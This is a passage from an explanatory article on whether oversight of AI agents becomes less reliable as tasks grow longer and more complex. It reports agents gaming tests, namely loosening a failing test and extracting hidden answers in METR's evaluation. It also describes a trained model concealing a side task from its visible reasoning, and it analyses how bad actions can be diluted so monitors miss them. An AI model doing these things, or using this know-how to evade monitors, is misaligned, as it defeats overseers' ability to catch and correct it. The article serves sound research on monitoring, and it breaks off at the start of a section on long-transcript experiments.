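# Does oversight reliability fall as the monitored task grows more complex?

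## What a monitor does and what makes a task complex

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. A monitor usually checks the agent's work, and it can be a person, another AI model, or a fixed rule such as an automated test. Agents make mistakes and occasionally do things nobody asked for, so it matters how often monitors notice. It is unclear whether monitors become less accurate as tasks get longer and their parts depend more on each other. If they do, a capable agent that meant to misbehave would have a reason to do it in the most complex tasks.

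The work given to agents is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that its researchers often run several sessions at once. Most everyday use is much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. But at the 99.9th percentile, these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and some multi-agent systems already ran for hours.

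Each run leaves a trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's reasoning (where visible), its actions and their results. The transcript is the trajectory's text as the monitor reads it. Its length is usually given in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, each a little shorter than an English word on average. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, the length of several novels, and most of that text is routine.

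### One night of coding

In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Blahunka (2026) timed every second of a night in which agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes each. One Claude Code session acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, it started a new agent, which wrote a plan for the manager to approve, built the feature, and added automated tests and a screen recording to show that it worked. Two reviewers then checked the change at the same time, one a new agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus and the other OpenAI's GPT. The building agent fixed the problems they found and showed again that the feature worked, and the manager merged it into the app.

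The manager, the tests and the two reviewers all served as monitors on this job. Suppose, though Blahunka describes no such case, that a test kept failing on the seventh feature and the agent loosened the test instead of fixing the code. The test now passes, so it is useless as a monitor. A reviewer who reads only the finished change can see that the agent edited a test but has to guess why. A reviewer with the whole transcript can find the failures that came before the edit, provided they stand out from the routine actions around them.

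A monitor detects a problem when it reports that something went wrong with the seventh feature, and localizes it when it identifies the action at which the agent loosened the test. Localization is harder, and more useful to whoever has to repair the damage. Monitors also differ in their review unit, the number of actions they judge in one decision. A person who approves every command has a review unit of one. Blahunka's reviewers judged a whole feature at a time, and someone who only looked over the transcripts in the morning could judge the entire night's actions as one unit.

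Large developers layer their monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a stage of automated investigation come next, and people respond at the end. An accuracy figure for "the monitor" may therefore describe one layer or the whole system, and the two figures can differ a great deal.

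### Catch rates, false alarms and rare events

A monitor's catch rate is the share of bad cases that it flags (statisticians call this recall). Its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. The catch rate means nothing alone, because a monitor that flags everything catches everything. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, therefore score AI monitors by informedness, an old statistic that puts both rates into one number:

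informedness = catch rate − false-alarm rate

A monitor that flags 30% of runs at random will flag 30% of the bad runs and 30% of the good ones, so it scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. One that flags every run also scores 0, since 1 − 1 = 0. One that flags every bad run and no good ones scores 1.

Measuring how complexity affects a monitor requires false alarm rates as well as catch rates. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad cases in short transcripts with 10% false alarms, and 95% in long transcripts with 70% false alarms. Its catch rate rises, but its informedness (catch rate minus false alarm rate) falls from 0.70 to 0.25, because it is mostly just flagging more transcripts, good and bad. A study that published only the catch rates would wrongly suggest that the monitor works better on long transcripts.

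Some monitors give a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and their operators choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases wrongly flagged. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often compute the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. This probability is called the AUC ("area under the curve"), and random guessing gives 0.5.

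None of these measures takes account of how rare bad behavior is. Take 10,000 runs of which 10 are bad, and a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good runs | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

The monitor has a high informedness of 0.88, but only 9 of its roughly 209 flags are true, about one in 23. Someone has to review the other 200. For even half of the flags to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has the same informedness, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most one more bad run.

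Whether that trade is worth making depends on what each kind of error costs. Han and colleagues allow for this with a weight, w, on the false-alarm rate:

utility = catch rate − w × false-alarm rate

Here w is the number of good cases per bad case, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. In the example there are 999 good runs for every bad one, so plain informedness (w = 1) is the right score only if a missed bad run does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm. If it does 100 times as much, w is about 10. The monitor with 2% false alarms then scores 0.70, and the one with 10% scores slightly below zero, which is worse than having no monitor. Han and colleagues note that a monitor that blocks too much good work also creates pressure to override it or switch it off. The formula leaves this out unless someone includes it in the harm from a false alarm.

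The rates also need a stated denominator. A 2% false-alarm rate per action can produce far more false alarms than a 2% rate per run, since one run can contain hundreds of actions.

### Steps, text and interaction

People may call a task complex because the agent takes many steps, because the monitor has to read a lot of text, or because the task has many interacting components. Components are parts of the task, such as files, services or other agents, and they interact when their effects depend on one another.

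The number of steps in a task, the amount of text and the number of dependencies can vary independently. A command can print a log of 100,000 lines in one step. A two-line change to the code that decides who may log in is also one step, but its effects depend on every other part of the program that relies on that code, and a monitor may need to know all of those parts to judge whether the change is safe.

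METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by a group that evaluates AI agents, contains a useful test for distinguishing tasks that are merely large from tasks whose parts interact. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. It applies the same reasoning to searching ten million words of text for a few hidden items. Its contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

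The same test applies to checking the work as to doing it. If a bad action is recognizable on its own, an overlong transcript can be split and each piece given to a fresh monitor. If the action is bad only in light of something 400 steps earlier, or of what another agent was doing at the time, splitting the transcript may remove the evidence. More reading capacity helps with long transcripts but may do little to help a monitor connect an action to the context that makes it bad.

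A larger number of steps also makes oversight harder in itself, most visibly for people. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. The other is that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. These figures measure whether anyone was involved at all, not how well people judge the steps they look at.

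"Length" is also ambiguous here. METR's time horizons express a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need for it, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An eight-hour task may therefore leave a fairly short transcript, and an agent that struggles with an easy task may leave a very long one.

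### Why real runs do not settle the question

Sorting real runs by length and comparing how well monitors did on each group would not isolate the effect of length. Han and colleagues point out that in natural trajectories, the length under review varies together with the difficulty of the task, the type of error and the position of the error. Any of these could cause a drop in accuracy on long runs.

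Task difficulty can change a monitor's measured accuracy even when the monitor has no skill. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work in October 2026. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate varied more across kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A monitor that marked every run "not completed unaided" without reading it would be right 54% of the time on the shorter tasks and 65% on the longer ones, so it would seem to improve as tasks got longer.

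Longer runs also allow new kinds of errors. Besides the wrong file names and misread instructions that can occur in a short run, a long run can include a decision at step 300 that breaks a condition the user set at step 12. An error in a run of a thousand actions may also be followed by hundreds of others, some of which make the damage obvious and some of which hide it.

People probably give their longest tasks to their strongest agents, so a monitor's weak results on long runs may partly reflect the strength of those agents rather than the length of the runs. Averages across monitors can also mislead. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were near-perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

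Finally, measuring a monitor's reliability requires knowing which runs were bad. If the labels come from earlier monitoring, bad runs that every monitor missed are labeled good, and there is no way to know how many of them are long.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and concealment

"Bad" has so far covered very different things. One is an honest mistake, in which the agent tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong. The agent hides nothing, and the assumption that failed may even appear in its visible reasoning. Catching the mistake requires knowledge of the right result, which the monitor may lack on a hard task.

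Misbehavior can also arise without a plan, typically when an agent meets an obstacle and takes a forbidden way around it. METR (2026) observed this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it sought information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. It says that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts, since any cheating it missed would have counted as a success. Such cases also occur outside tests. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together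 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that it had observed over the previous six months.

Deliberate concealment differs because the agent works against the monitor. Researchers mostly study it in models they have trained or instructed to behave this way. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a version of the model Kimi-K2.6 that was trained as a test case and given side tasks alongside its main work. In one run, it deleted emails while its visible reasoning dealt only with the main task. The original model, given the same job, discussed the side task openly.

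Among the runs in which the side task succeeded, the trained model generally became easier to monitor as the trajectory grew longer, and instructions to hide reduced detection most in the shorter runs. The researchers suggest that concealment is harder to keep up over a long run. This is plausible, since each step gives the agent another chance to reveal what it is hiding, but the result comes from only the successful runs of one trained model, and other agents may behave differently. Length might have the opposite effect on the detection of an honest mistake, which may happen once and then be hard to find among the steps that follow. A finding about how length affects the detection of mistakes therefore can't be assumed to apply to concealment, or the other way around.

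### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what must happen under stated assumptions, such as how the parts of a task depend on one another, but not how large the effect is for a real monitor. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because a researcher can hold the difficulty and type of error fixed. For example, the researcher can put the same bad action into a short transcript and a long one, or show a monitor the same action on its own and in a batch. These experiments are somewhat artificial, since the errors are usually planted and the added text is often filler unrelated to them.

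Tests on recorded agent runs use errors that agents really made, but they also reintroduce the confounds. Studies of code review include many human monitors, though a reviewer usually sees a finished change without the trajectory behind it. Observation of agents in daily use can establish how often people look, approve or interrupt. It rarely yields a catch rate, because nobody knows how many bad actions occurred. The investigation of a single incident with about 1,200 interacting agents provides evidence about large-scale interaction, which the experiments mostly lack. However, it is only one case, and there is no simpler case to compare it with.

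## What theory predicts about length, interaction and checking

Simple probability models make conflicting predictions about whether longer runs are harder to check. The predictions depend mostly on how many signs of misbehavior a run contains and whether a monitor can judge each step without knowing about the others.

### One bad step among many

In a simple example, a monitor gives every step a suspicion score and flags the run if any score passes a threshold. The scores of ordinary steps are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bad run contains one bad step, whose score averages 3. The monitor is good by most standards, since a bad step would outscore a single ordinary step 98% of the time (an AUC of 0.98).

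On a run of one step, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The same threshold would flag 63% of good runs of 100 steps, because every step is another chance to cross it (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). To hold the false-alarm rate at 1% for a run of n steps, the operator has to raise the threshold t until

Φ(t)^n = 0.99

where Φ(t) is the share of ordinary scores that fall below t. The bad step then crosses the threshold with probability

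catch rate = 1 − Φ(t − 3)

With 100 steps, Φ(t) must be 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, so t is 3.72. The catch rate is then 1 − Φ(0.72), or 24%.

| Steps in the run | Threshold | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 10 | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 10% |

These rates count only the flags that the bad step triggers. Including flags from ordinary steps in the same run would add less than one percentage point.

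The monitor scores each step as accurately in a long run as in a short one. It is more likely to miss the bad step in a long run because there are more ordinary steps, any of which might score higher. Among 1,000 ordinary steps, the highest score averages about 3.2, slightly above the bad step's average.

A better way of combining the scores would help the monitor only up to a point. Statisticians have studied the same problem of finding a few shifted values, at unknown positions, among many ordinary ones. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a detection boundary. If the shift is too small for the number of values, then as that number grows, no test can tell data with shifted values from data without them. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended these boundaries from the normal distribution to a much wider range of distributions.

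Dilution matters less when the bad step is more conspicuous. If that step's score averaged 6 instead of 3, the monitor would still catch it 96% of the time among 1,000 steps. Dilution mainly makes slightly odd actions harder to detect, and does little to hide something as obvious as deleting a production database. The model also leaves out context, since the monitor scores each step alone, and it assumes the bad step comes at a random point. If the agent chooses when to act, the problem becomes a game between an inspector and a violator.

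### Many small traces

Some misbehavior takes many steps. An agent that copies a customer database in small pieces, or that has to keep its files consistent with a false account of its work, leaves a trace each time. If a bad run contains 60 traces and the monitor notices each one with a probability of only 5%, the probability that it notices at least one is

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95

The same monitor would miss a single trace 95% of the time.

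This calculation treats the 60 chances as independent, which is optimistic. A monitor that misses one trace because it doesn't understand the database will probably miss the other 59 for the same reason. In the extreme case, where it catches either all of them or none, its catch rate stays at 5% however long the run is.

Ordinary steps can also look like traces. If the monitor mistakes just one innocent step in 1,000 for a trace, and flags a run at the first trace it sees, it will flag 63% of good runs of 1,000 steps. It does better to add up the scores of all the steps and flag runs with a high total. Suppose each trace raises the score of its step by one standard deviation. Then k traces raise the total by k, while the random variation in a total of n scores has a standard deviation of √n, so bad runs stand k/√n standard deviations above good ones. With run-level false alarms at 1% again,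 the catch rates are:

| Traces | Steps in the run | Separation (k/√n) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 80% |

In this model, longer runs are easier to check if the number of traces grows faster than the square root of the number of steps, and harder if it grows more slowly. An agent that loosens a test leaves one trace whether it works for an hour or a week. An agent that continuously conceals something leaves more traces the longer it runs, which would explain why the trained version of Kimi-K2.6 generally became easier to monitor as its runs lengthened.

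### Components that affect one another

When a monitor has to consider how the parts of a task combine, the number of combinations grows faster than the number of parts. A task with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. The number of groups of three rises from 120 to 161,700. A reviewer with time to examine 45 pairs could examine every pair in the smaller task but fewer than 1% of the pairs in the larger one.

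Having enough time to check every pair would not fully solve the problem, because each pair adds another chance of a false alarm. Applying the dilution calculation to pairs instead of steps, with one harmful pair that scores 3 standard deviations high, gives a catch rate of about 30% for 10 components and 5% for 100.

The pair count is an upper limit, though, and well-designed systems stay far below it. If each of 100 components interacts with at most five others, there are at most 250 interacting pairs, and this maximum grows in proportion to the number of components. Engineers divide programs into modules partly to limit interactions in this way. But this helps a monitor only if it can identify which pairs interact. Two agents that overwrite the same file or exhaust the same memory interact even if no diagram of the system shows a connection between them.

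### How much a transcript can reveal

The models discussed so far describe particular monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (Xin Xu, Carnegie Mellon University, September 2026) derives a limit that applies to every monitor that reads one transcript, even a perfectly intelligent one.

Good runs produce some transcripts more often than others, and so do bad runs. Any monitor with a fixed way of deciding amounts to a set F of transcripts that it flags, so its informedness is the probability that a bad run produces a transcript in F minus the probability that a good run does:

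informedness = P_bad(F) − P_good(F)

The total variation distance, TV, is by definition the largest value that this difference can take for any set of transcripts. No monitor's informedness can therefore exceed TV. Xu states the result in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good runs that the monitor approves, which equals ½ + ½ × informedness. Hence

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

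A monitor reaches the limit by flagging exactly those transcripts that bad runs produce more often than good runs do. Deciding partly at random does not help, because a random monitor only averages the results of several fixed ones. In a world with just three possible transcripts, the numbers might be:

| Transcript | Share of good runs | Share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
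| C | 10% | 50% |

The best monitor flags C. It catches 50% of bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, so TV is 0.4 and the highest possible balanced accuracy is 70%. Flagging B as well would raise both rates by 30 percentage points, so balanced accuracy would stay at 70%.

The bound helps to separate two effects of length. Adding irrelevant text to a transcript cannot lower TV, because a monitor could ignore the addition. If a monitor does worse on a padded transcript, the drop comes from the monitor's own limitations. In the dilution model, TV falls as the run grows, because the bad step could be anywhere and good and bad runs become more alike.

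*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves that reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts never lowers an ideal monitor's accuracy, and raises it by at most √(2I). Here I is the information that the reasoning carries about the behavior in question beyond what the prompt provides, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits). If a very long piece of reasoning carries only 0.005 nats of this information, it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

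### Missing evidence, missing knowledge and unused evidence

Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from perfect accuracy into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½ TV_H − balanced accuracy)

The term ½ − ½ TV is the irreducible loss, which arises because the transcript lacks the evidence. TV_H is the best separation achievable with rules that a monitor could form from its own background knowledge. The middle term is therefore the knowledge loss, which arises when the evidence is in the transcript but the monitor lacks a fact needed to recognize that evidence. The remainder is the utilization loss, which arises when the monitor has both the evidence and the knowledge but still gets the answer wrong.

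A more complex task could make a monitor more likely to fail in any of three ways. The evidence may be in another agent's transcript, the monitor may lack information about how an unusual system should behave, or it may miss a line that it would have interpreted correctly if shown that line alone. These failures need different remedies, since a more capable monitor doesn't help when nobody recorded the evidence.

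To measure these losses, Xu built a test in which TV was known exactly. A customer asks an online service for an item of personal data, such as a delivery address, and the assistant replies with a value. In a leak, the value belongs to another customer. If it is another plausible address drawn at random from the same list, leaks and correct replies look identical and TV is 0. In a chosen fraction of the leaks, Xu instead used a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address, so TV equals that fraction.

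When every leak contained a value of the wrong kind, a 20-line program that checked each value against the list for that item scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Recognizing that a blood type is not an address requires no special knowledge, so their average shortfall of 39.1 points was all utilization loss. Adding one sentence asking the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the extra sentence made no difference, as the bound requires.

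Xu also tested leaks marked by one particular plausible value, which only someone who knew how the test worked could pick out. The models scored 49.8%, and almost all of this loss came from missing knowledge.

The nine models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a one-sentence instruction removed most of the loss, so the 60.9% figure is a poor guide to how current monitors perform. The experiment also shows that monitors can fail to use plain evidence even in exchanges only two lines long.

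### Watching many channels

When the transcript lacks the evidence, a monitor can look for it elsewhere. For the plausible-looking leaks, it can have the service rerun the same request with different data in the other customers' accounts. If the answer changes, it depended on someone else's data. Xu found that the nine models averaged 90.0% when they had two actual runs and an explicit rule for comparing them. Models that had only one run and were told to imagine the other scored 50.4%.

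But answers also change for innocent reasons, since language models rarely word a reply the same way twice. The monitor has to choose which parts of the answer to compare. Xu calls these parts channels, and assumes that a leak is equally likely to appear in any of m channels and that each channel changes innocently with probability q. A monitor that watches s of them and flags any change has

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (s/m) × (1 − q)^s

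s/m is the chance that the leak is in a watched channel, and (1 − q)^s is the chance that no watched channel has changed for an innocent reason. Watching more channels raises the first chance and lowers the second.

If q is 10%, the best choice is to watch nine or ten channels, however many exist. This gives a balanced accuracy of 67% with 10 channels in total, but only 52% with 100, which is barely better than guessing. For large m, the monitor's advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/(qm), and no selection of channels avoids this.

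In the matching experiment, models told to compare only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Models told to flag any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

If the monitor compares meanings instead of wording, and so cuts innocent changes from 10% to 0.1% per channel, the formula predicts that it can watch all 100 channels with a balanced accuracy of 95%. Large systems become much easier to monitor when their normal behavior is predictable. The formula assumes that channels vary independently and that the leak is equally likely to be in any of them. A monitor that knows where leaks usually occur can do better than the formula predicts.

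### Checking one step at a time

Mathematical proofs are an extreme case of long work that computers can check without any loss of reliability. In the programming language Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called a kernel verifies that each step follows from fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

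The machine checks took much less than a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one checker that accepted all 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, written independently, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed again when the work was repeated on a different university's computers.

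The kernel is as certain to reject an invalid step in a proof of 17 million lines as in one of 17 lines, because it checks whether the rules allow each step instead of assigning a suspicion score. The answer is yes or no, with no random variation, so there is no threshold to raise as the proof grows. Steps do depend on one another, sometimes across millions of lines, but a later step can use an earlier result only in the exact form in which the proof states it. The kernel can therefore check the later step without revisiting how the earlier result was derived.

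An error in the kernel could still make it accept an invalid proof, so the Lean and Mathlib communities used several kernels written in different programming languages. Two of these kernels each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, provided standard set theory is consistent.

None of these checks establishes that the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement, but they allow zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The same post discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the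 code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never said that it did.

This part of the check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement is a single sentence built on definitions that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's main library. But a company called Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. So even in mathematics, the part of the work that needs human judgment can grow with the complexity of the subject.

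Checking a proof also takes much less work than understanding it. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. By November 22 it ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. After the kernels had finished checking the proof, a person who wanted to know *why* the theorem is true still had much to work out.

### Debate between AIs

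Few tasks come with a kernel, so researchers have looked for other ways to reduce a large judgment to a small one. In AI debate, proposed in 2018, one AI defends a piece of work, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function's steps, and the attacker disputes one of them, a call to an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

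In principle, debate lets a judge oversee much larger computations with little extra reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a computation by its number of logic gates, the elementary operations that combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads only that gate's location, its output and its two inputs, which takes about log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s gates. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

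The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error if there is one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Both sides might know that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest debater couldn't say where the argument failed.

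Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to be sure which, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. Splitting the claims into smaller ranges leaves the same problem.

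Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments worried them more, because they looked like honest ones. An honest argument can also be long, with many steps that must all be right. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only a 37% chance, and a judge who samples a few steps will almost always find them sound whether or not the whole argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may support only arguments small enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws. This matches the distinction between dilution and accumulation.

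### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge. The prover is rewarded only if it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward depends on the error's size.

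The prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that it cannot locate. Suppose it offers 10 subclaims, knowing that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 points, and another round of the same tactic reduces the error to about one point.

Honest provers are at a disadvantage when their arguments are delicate. An estimator can cast doubt on a correct conclusion by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims that it depends on. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For example, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do,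 and 1,000 for a conclusion that needs all 1,000 of its steps.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. In monitoring terms, it protects the catch rate by allowing false alarms on complicated work. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions. The bound on the estimator's computing effort contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for 10. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrects by redefining stability.

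*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the reliance on averages. In its protocol, the critic either picks a subclaim to examine or shows that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses. Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the defender's supporting citations must then be false, so a critic who checks a few at random will probably find a false one. If the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false citation could reverse the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50.

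Catching a lie in an argument with d levels of subclaims takes on the order of ρ^d attempts. If the argument has five levels and each claim rests on 99 others, there are 9.5 billion lowest-level subclaims, but with ρ = 4 catching the lie takes only about 1,000 attempts. The saving disappears for a chain in which every step matters. Splitting such a chain in half gives ρ = 2, and reaching a single step among T takes log₂(T) splits, so the debate needs about 2^(log₂ T) = T attempts, as many as there are steps.

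Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. For these protocols, difficulty depends on how sensitive the argument is and how many levels it has, so a chain of reasoning can be harder to check than a much larger body of evidence.

### Why agents' work is not like a proof

People who give work to agents usually can't write down every requirement in advance, as a mathematician can for a proof. Li and colleagues describe an agent that carries out a social science research project. Its instructions probably include the question and some data sources, but they may not include a rule against computing hundreds of statistics for different groups and building the paper around the most surprising one. Any competent researcher would object to that, even if every calculation were correct.

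How an agent gets its result also matters. A correct proof is acceptable however its author found it, and it does nothing while a computer checks it. The checkers of the Riemann proof worked from an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. An agent, however, changes files, sends messages and spends money as it works. If it reads private emails to write a program, the result is bad even if the program passes every test, and checking the finished program would not reveal what the agent did.

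Some of these problems would remain even if debate reliably produced correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can behave honestly, within the rules of their task, and still reveal through the transcript information they should have withheld.

Automated tests are the closest thing most software has to a formal specification. They cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent allowed to edit them can weaken the specification, as happened when the agent loosened a test on the seventh feature of the iPhone app.

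Some requirements on agents, however, are exact and can be checked one action at a time. A fixed rule can determine whether each command stayed inside a permitted folder or contacted only approved addresses, as reliably at step 100,000 as at step 10. A developer can also design a task so that more of its requirements take this form, for example by giving the agent no access to email. People and AI models still have to judge whether the permitted actions were the right ones, which often depends on the user's intentions and on everything else the agent has done.

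## Experiments that lengthen the transcript an AI monitor reads

The most direct way to test the effect of length is to add harmless text to a transcript that contains a known bad action and see whether an AI monitor still finds the action. Monitors often get worse in these experiments, but by very different amounts. Some miss more bad actions, while others start to treat good ones as suspicious.

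### Language models and long inputs

Language models lose accuracy on long inputs in many tasks besides monitoring. Willison (2025) traces the term "context rot" to a June 2025 comment on the forum Hacker News. The commenter had noticed that a model's output got worse as a session filled with distractions and dead ends.

A month later, Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, published *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks. In one, the researchers placed a sentence in a long stretch of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. Accuracy fell as the surrounding text grew, although the question and answer stayed the same. It fell faster when the question and answer were less similar in meaning.

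Accuracy fell when the text also contained a passage that nearly answered the question, and it fell further with four such passages. If the question was about writing advice from a college classmate, for example, the distractor might be advice from a professor. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

Longer input seems to reduce performance even when the added text isn't distracting. In an experiment by Du and colleagues (2025), as summarized on the reference page *Context Rot*, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance still fell when the added text was only blank space.

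The models in those experiments are now old, but the problem persisted into 2026. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four leading open models tended to stop early and give uncertain answers as their context filled during long searches.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes the amount of text a model accepts from its effective context length, the longest input at which it still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model may find a single fact in 128,000 tokens but fail on much shorter inputs when a code change depends on how several files fit together. The review cites a 2025 test of nine models on tasks that required understanding long code. Performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models accepted between 128,000 and a million. Monitoring a coding agent is closer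 to this kind of work than to finding a single fact in a long text.

### The same bad action after 800,000 tokens

Until recently, tests of AI monitors rarely used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, which is much shorter than many real coding sessions. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 on much longer transcripts. Each model classified transcripts by whether they contained harmful actions, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for its own automated monitoring.

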